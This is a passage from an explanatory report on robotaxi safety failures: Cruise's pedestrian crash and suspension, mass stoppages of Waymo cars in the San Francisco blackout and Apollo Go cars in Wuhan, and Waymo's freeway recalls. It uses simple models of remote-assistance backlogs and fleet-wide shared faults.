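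The update would not have prevented the first impact, because it changes only what the car does after a collision. The car could still speed up towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk or fail to anticipate a collision in the next lane. The recall report does not mention the mislabelled map. A better estimate of the point of impact would also not help if a car struck somebody with its side and caught their coat in a wheel, because the car would correctly diagnose a side impact and pulling over would still be dangerous.

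NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians, including in crosswalks. It closed that investigation with this recall.

Cruise estimated that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The crash was the first pedestrian injury in just over 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such event in 5 million miles would be about 39% if the true rate were one in 10 million miles, and about 5% if it were one in 100 million. The crash therefore fits the pessimistic end of the range better. Even a rare fault matters in a large fleet, because 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks.

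### The end of the service

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023), issued on 24 October, stopped Cruise's commercial robotaxi service because the department judged the vehicles unsafe for public operation. The department also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the pull-over at a meeting the day after the crash. A companion order (California DMV, 2023) suspended driverless testing. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably tried to show the department the full video over a poor internet connection, but that its staff should have told the officials about the dragging.

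The pedestrian survived with severe injuries and reportedly received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff. Cruise restarted supervised driving on 14 May 2024, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024). In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

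## San Francisco and Wuhan: robotaxi fleets that stopped together

When one robotaxi stops in the road, other drivers can usually go around it, and a remote worker can usually get it moving again. Both become much harder when many cars stop at once, as they did in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. These failures differ from the Cruise crash, in which the car did harm by moving when it should have stayed still.

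### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, states that the robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

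At some signals, however, the cars first requested a confirmation check from remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* explains that a remote worker advises the car on the safest action rather than driving it, and the car then typically proceeds. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

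One passenger, Michele Riva, told Fortune (2025) that the car had kept going in a quieter part of the city, even with people crossing the street. A minute from the destination, it stopped without warning in front of a crowded intersection with dead traffic lights.

City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). If all of them happened at dark signals, that would be about one for every four or five successful crossings, but ordinary congestion may have caused some. Waymo told the state's utilities regulator in a filing that without an expert review of each stoppage, nobody can be certain the car needed the help it received. Some cars may have been waiting for permission to do what they would have done correctly without it.

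At a hearing in March 2026, officials showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymo cars. Waymo's filing mentions two cars that emergency workers had to disengage and move by hand. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. According to the county transport authority, SFCTA, Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had slowed its responses both to the cars and on the hotline.

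Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately. Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Tow truck operators spent hours removing cars before the service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

### Too many requests, or no connection

The blackout also knocked out cellular networks. Experts told Axios they suspected the cars had lost contact with the remote staff, but Waymo's later explanation describes only a backlog. Extra staff can shorten a backlog but cannot help a car that has no connection.

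Waymo's explanation is probably at least partly right. Many cars must have had a working connection when Waymo told them to pull over, and the company gave the same explanation at the hearing. But poor connections could have added to the backlog by slowing each check, and Waymo has not ruled this out in its account.

Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that the risk should have been obvious because California loses power all the time.

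### How the wait grows

Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose a hypothetical operator has 3,000 cars in a city and 40 remote staff, who each take 30 seconds per request. Together they can clear 80 requests a minute. On a normal evening, 20 requests arrive each minute and cars hardly wait. Then the traffic lights fail and 200 arrive each minute. The backlog grows by 120 a minute and reaches 1,200 after ten minutes, so a car that sends a request at that point waits 1,200 ÷ 80 = 15 minutes.

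In general, if *a* requests arrive and the staff clear *c* each minute, and *a* is larger than *c*, a car that sends a request *t* minutes into the surge waits

*t* × (*a*/*c* − 1) minutes.

The table applies this to some variations, ten minutes into the surge.

| Situation | Arriving per minute | Cleared per minute | Backlog | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surge described above | 200 | 80 | 1,200 | 15 min |
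| Each request takes 45 seconds | 200 | 53 | 1,467 | 27.5 min |
| Twice as many staff | 200 | 160 | 400 | 2.5 min |
| Half as many requests | 100 | 80 | 200 | 2.5 min |
| Twice the staff, half the requests | 100 | 160 | 0 | Almost none |

The second row is realistic in a blackout because a jammed intersection takes longer to judge than an empty one. In the third and fourth rows, halving the requests shortens the wait as much as hiring 40 more people.

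The backlog cannot grow forever, because a waiting car sends no further requests. But each stopped car can block others, which may then need help too. Even if requests fell back to 20 a minute after ten minutes, the staff would need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog. By then, many of the intersections would have changed since the cars sent their requests. Software that withdrew a request once the way was clear would save the staff some work.

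### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that driverless taxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu says 100 or more cars stopped, including some on elevated roads. A Chinese commentary published 100 days later, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the figure at 80 to 100 and reports several rear-end collisions in which drivers could not avoid a stopped car. Police said nobody was injured.

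Some passengers reached help much faster than others. One, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), said the car moved jerkily at first, then turned a corner and stopped. A message on the screen said the driving system was abnormal and staff would arrive in about five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached customer service within seconds, and got out through a door that opened normally. Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up each time. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), it took more than 20 calls to the customer service number to reach anyone.

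Passengers were less able to get out on an elevated road with fast traffic. The commentary describes a passenger who spent nearly two hours in a car on such a road before traffic police came to help. The car's stable, stopped state was itself dangerous for that passenger.

The public explanations of the cause come from sources of very different weight:

- Police made a preliminary finding of "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing.
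- A customer service worker told the first passenger that there was a network fault.
- Unnamed industry insiders, quoted by FintecDaily from another Chinese outlet, thought that something unexpected had triggered the cars' safety self-checks and that they had stopped deliberately.
- The 100-day commentary states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped under their "minimal risk strategy", but it names no source.

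All four could be true at once. A lost cloud connection is a network fault, police could reasonably call it a system failure, and a self-check could have responded to it by stopping the cars. But only the police statement is official, and it is the vaguest. Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the findings of its investigation. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause.

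Caixin Global puts Apollo Go's Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, so about a tenth of it stopped in the road. A complete loss of the cloud service should have affected every car in use. Either most of the fleet was off the road that evening, the fault reached only some of the cars, or the counts are too low.

Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan the next day, and China stopped granting robotaxi permits for several months. On 23 July, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that the country was authorising robotaxis again. Apollo Go's cars returned to Wuhan at the beginning of August, in three outer districts with simpler roads and less traffic than the centre. In one of them, users could place an order but waited a long time without a car accepting it.

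### Why a safe stop for one car can be unsafe for a fleet

Engineers define the minimal risk condition for a single vehicle, but whether stopping is a good fallback also depends on how many other vehicles stop at the same time.

Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each one gets stuck for ten minutes once in every 100 hours of driving. If they fail independently, fewer than two are stuck at any moment on average, and 100 will almost never be stuck together. A fault that affects all the cars at once can leave 100 stuck together, however reliable each car is on its own, just as a shared flaw can make three identical networks vote for the same wrong answer.

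Suppose an ambulance has to cross 20 of the city's 1,000 intersections, and the stuck cars are at random ones. With two stuck cars, the ambulance has about a 4% chance of meeting at least one. With 100, the chance is 88%, and it would meet two on average. The operator may also have enough remote staff and tow trucks to clear two cars but not 100.

Cars in a fleet can share several kinds of trigger. In Wuhan, the trigger may have been a network connection. In San Francisco, it was the blackout, which led many cars to follow the same cautious rule and overload the same remote staff. A trained model that every car runs can also be a shared trigger.

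Some robotaxis in San Francisco also blocked each other. According to an analysis at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. For example, a worker may correctly tell one car to go ahead, but it can't move if another robotaxi is in its path.

### Five ways to limit a mass stoppage

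Waymo chose to give its cars more authority by sending them information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". The cars then make fewer requests to remote staff, but this also removes a human check. Whether that is safe depends on how often the staff stopped a car from making a mistake. If they had done so once in every 1,000 checks, dropping 1,600 checks would let through one or two mistakes in an evening. Waymo's account does not include this rate.

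A later recall showed one way a car with more authority could go wrong. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its software because of how it responded to police directing traffic by hand, as they had at some intersections during the blackout. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car was obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the cars by 6 November.

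The second option is spare remote capacity. Cummings told Insurance Journal (2025) that the federal government should regulate remote operations and ensure backups for a catastrophic failure. In the invented example, the operator would need 100 staff to keep up with 200 requests a minute, and 60 of them would have little to do on most evenings. Sharing staff between cities would make this cheaper, as long as only one city has an emergency at a time. Koopman suggested holding mock disaster drills with city officials, which could reveal a staff shortage before a real emergency.

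Staged software releases help against a different kind of fault. If an operator first installs an update on 50 of 1,000 cars, an error that stops them immediately affects only those 50. But no published account attributes either stoppage to a new release, and a gradual release is unlikely to reveal a weakness that appears only in a citywide blackout. The operator would have to test for such a weakness in simulation or by switching off the traffic signals at a test site.

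The fourth option, reaching the kerb without outside help, addresses a lost connection most directly. A car that has lost only its network still has working sensors, brakes and steering, so it could leave an elevated road at the next exit instead of stopping on it. It would need a stored map and software that does not rely on the cloud for each decision. This option would not help if the driving software had failed, which remains possible given the message on the screen in Wuhan.

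A limit on the number of cars works regardless of why they stop. In Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Hector Castellanos, an Uber and Lyft driver who competes with robotaxis for work, proposes that self-driving cars should make up no more than 5% of California's rideshare vehicles. A statewide limit would still allow many of them to operate in one district. A limit per area would address the hazard more directly but wouldn't eliminate it. With 50 stuck cars instead of 100, the ambulance's chance of meeting one falls from 88% to 64%.

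The San Francisco fleet mainly needed fewer requests for help or more staff to answer them. If the network explanation is right, the cars in Wuhan needed to be able to reach a safe place without help. An operator that prepares for only one of these problems is still vulnerable to the other.

### A whole fleet taken off the freeway

Another way to handle a shared weakness is to stop using the function that has it, as Waymo did with freeway driving. In 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the spring incidents, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the report on the autumn incidents.

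| Date in 2026 | Incident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again and later recalls 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving with updated software |
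| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Waymo updates the software on 6 November |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic in San Francisco | |
| 11 November | | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | | Waymo files a second freeway recall |

NHTSA's report attributes the May incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Seven cars made much the same mistake on one day. One robotaxi driving through a line of cones is much stronger evidence about every other car with the same software than one human driver doing so is about other drivers.

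The November police incident involved what Californians call a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car weaves slowly across all lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back, for example while workers clear debris. Most drivers stay behind the patrol car even if they have never seen a traffic break before. The robotaxi tried to overtake, and the officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down.

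California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's cars from state freeways, calling their freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere else too. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

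The sources disagree about the date of an incident that matters for judging the 6 November update. The DMV says three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November. The recall report, as Wilkins quotes it, places an entry by three cars a few days after the update, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the date as 9 November. If the later date is right, or if these were separate incidents, cars were still entering closed lanes three days after an update meant to keep them out. If everything happened on 5 November, the incident came before the update and is not evidence that it failed.

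The freeway pause is graceful degradation imposed on a whole fleet. Waymo had offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 operating areas, and its cars still work on ordinary streets in all 13 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Some trips take longer, but most of the service remains. The restriction also does not depend on the part that failed, because a car that cannot recognise a construction zone can still avoid freeways. Its route planner needs only data on which roads are freeways. Hogan raises a possible exception, in which police direct traffic around an obstruction and onto a highway that the robotaxi may not use.

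Deciding when to restore the function was harder. Waymo retried freeway driving much as Hannibal retried a disabled leg, but each failed retry put road workers at risk. The summer's software update improved recognition of construction zones and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo had updated every driverless car by 29 June, and the incidents recorded in the November recall began on 1 October. The three months without a recorded incident would have suggested that the update had worked, although it is unclear how many closures the cars encountered in that time.

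The summer remedy also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. That is sensible for a single car, but it added to the work of the remote staff, whom the blackout had overloaded, while Waymo was trying to reduce requests at dark signals. For the November recall of 4,488 vehicles, the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways while Waymo develops another. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

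### What the rules require of a stopped car

Rules for driverless cars have mainly required a car to be able to stop safely by itself. The insiders quoted by FintecDaily say California requires driverless cars to have the minimal risk strategy. A car that stops in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on can meet this kind of requirement and still block a fire engine.

Starting in July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, requires operators to maintain an emergency telephone line for first responders. It also lets emergency officials send an operator a message marking out an area, which the operator then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid. After the blackout, the DMV said it was also drafting rules on remote drivers. San Francisco's officials and Waymo agree that the company has relied too much on first responders to move its disabled cars.

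China's approach requires more of the car itself. A draft mandatory standard, completed on 16 June 2026 and submitted for approval, covers unstable communications and failed remote assistance. According to the 100-day commentary, the car must respond reasonably in these cases using its onboard system alone, without relying on remote staff. A car that has lost its connection cannot receive an order to leave an area, so California's two-minute rule would not have cleared it from the road.
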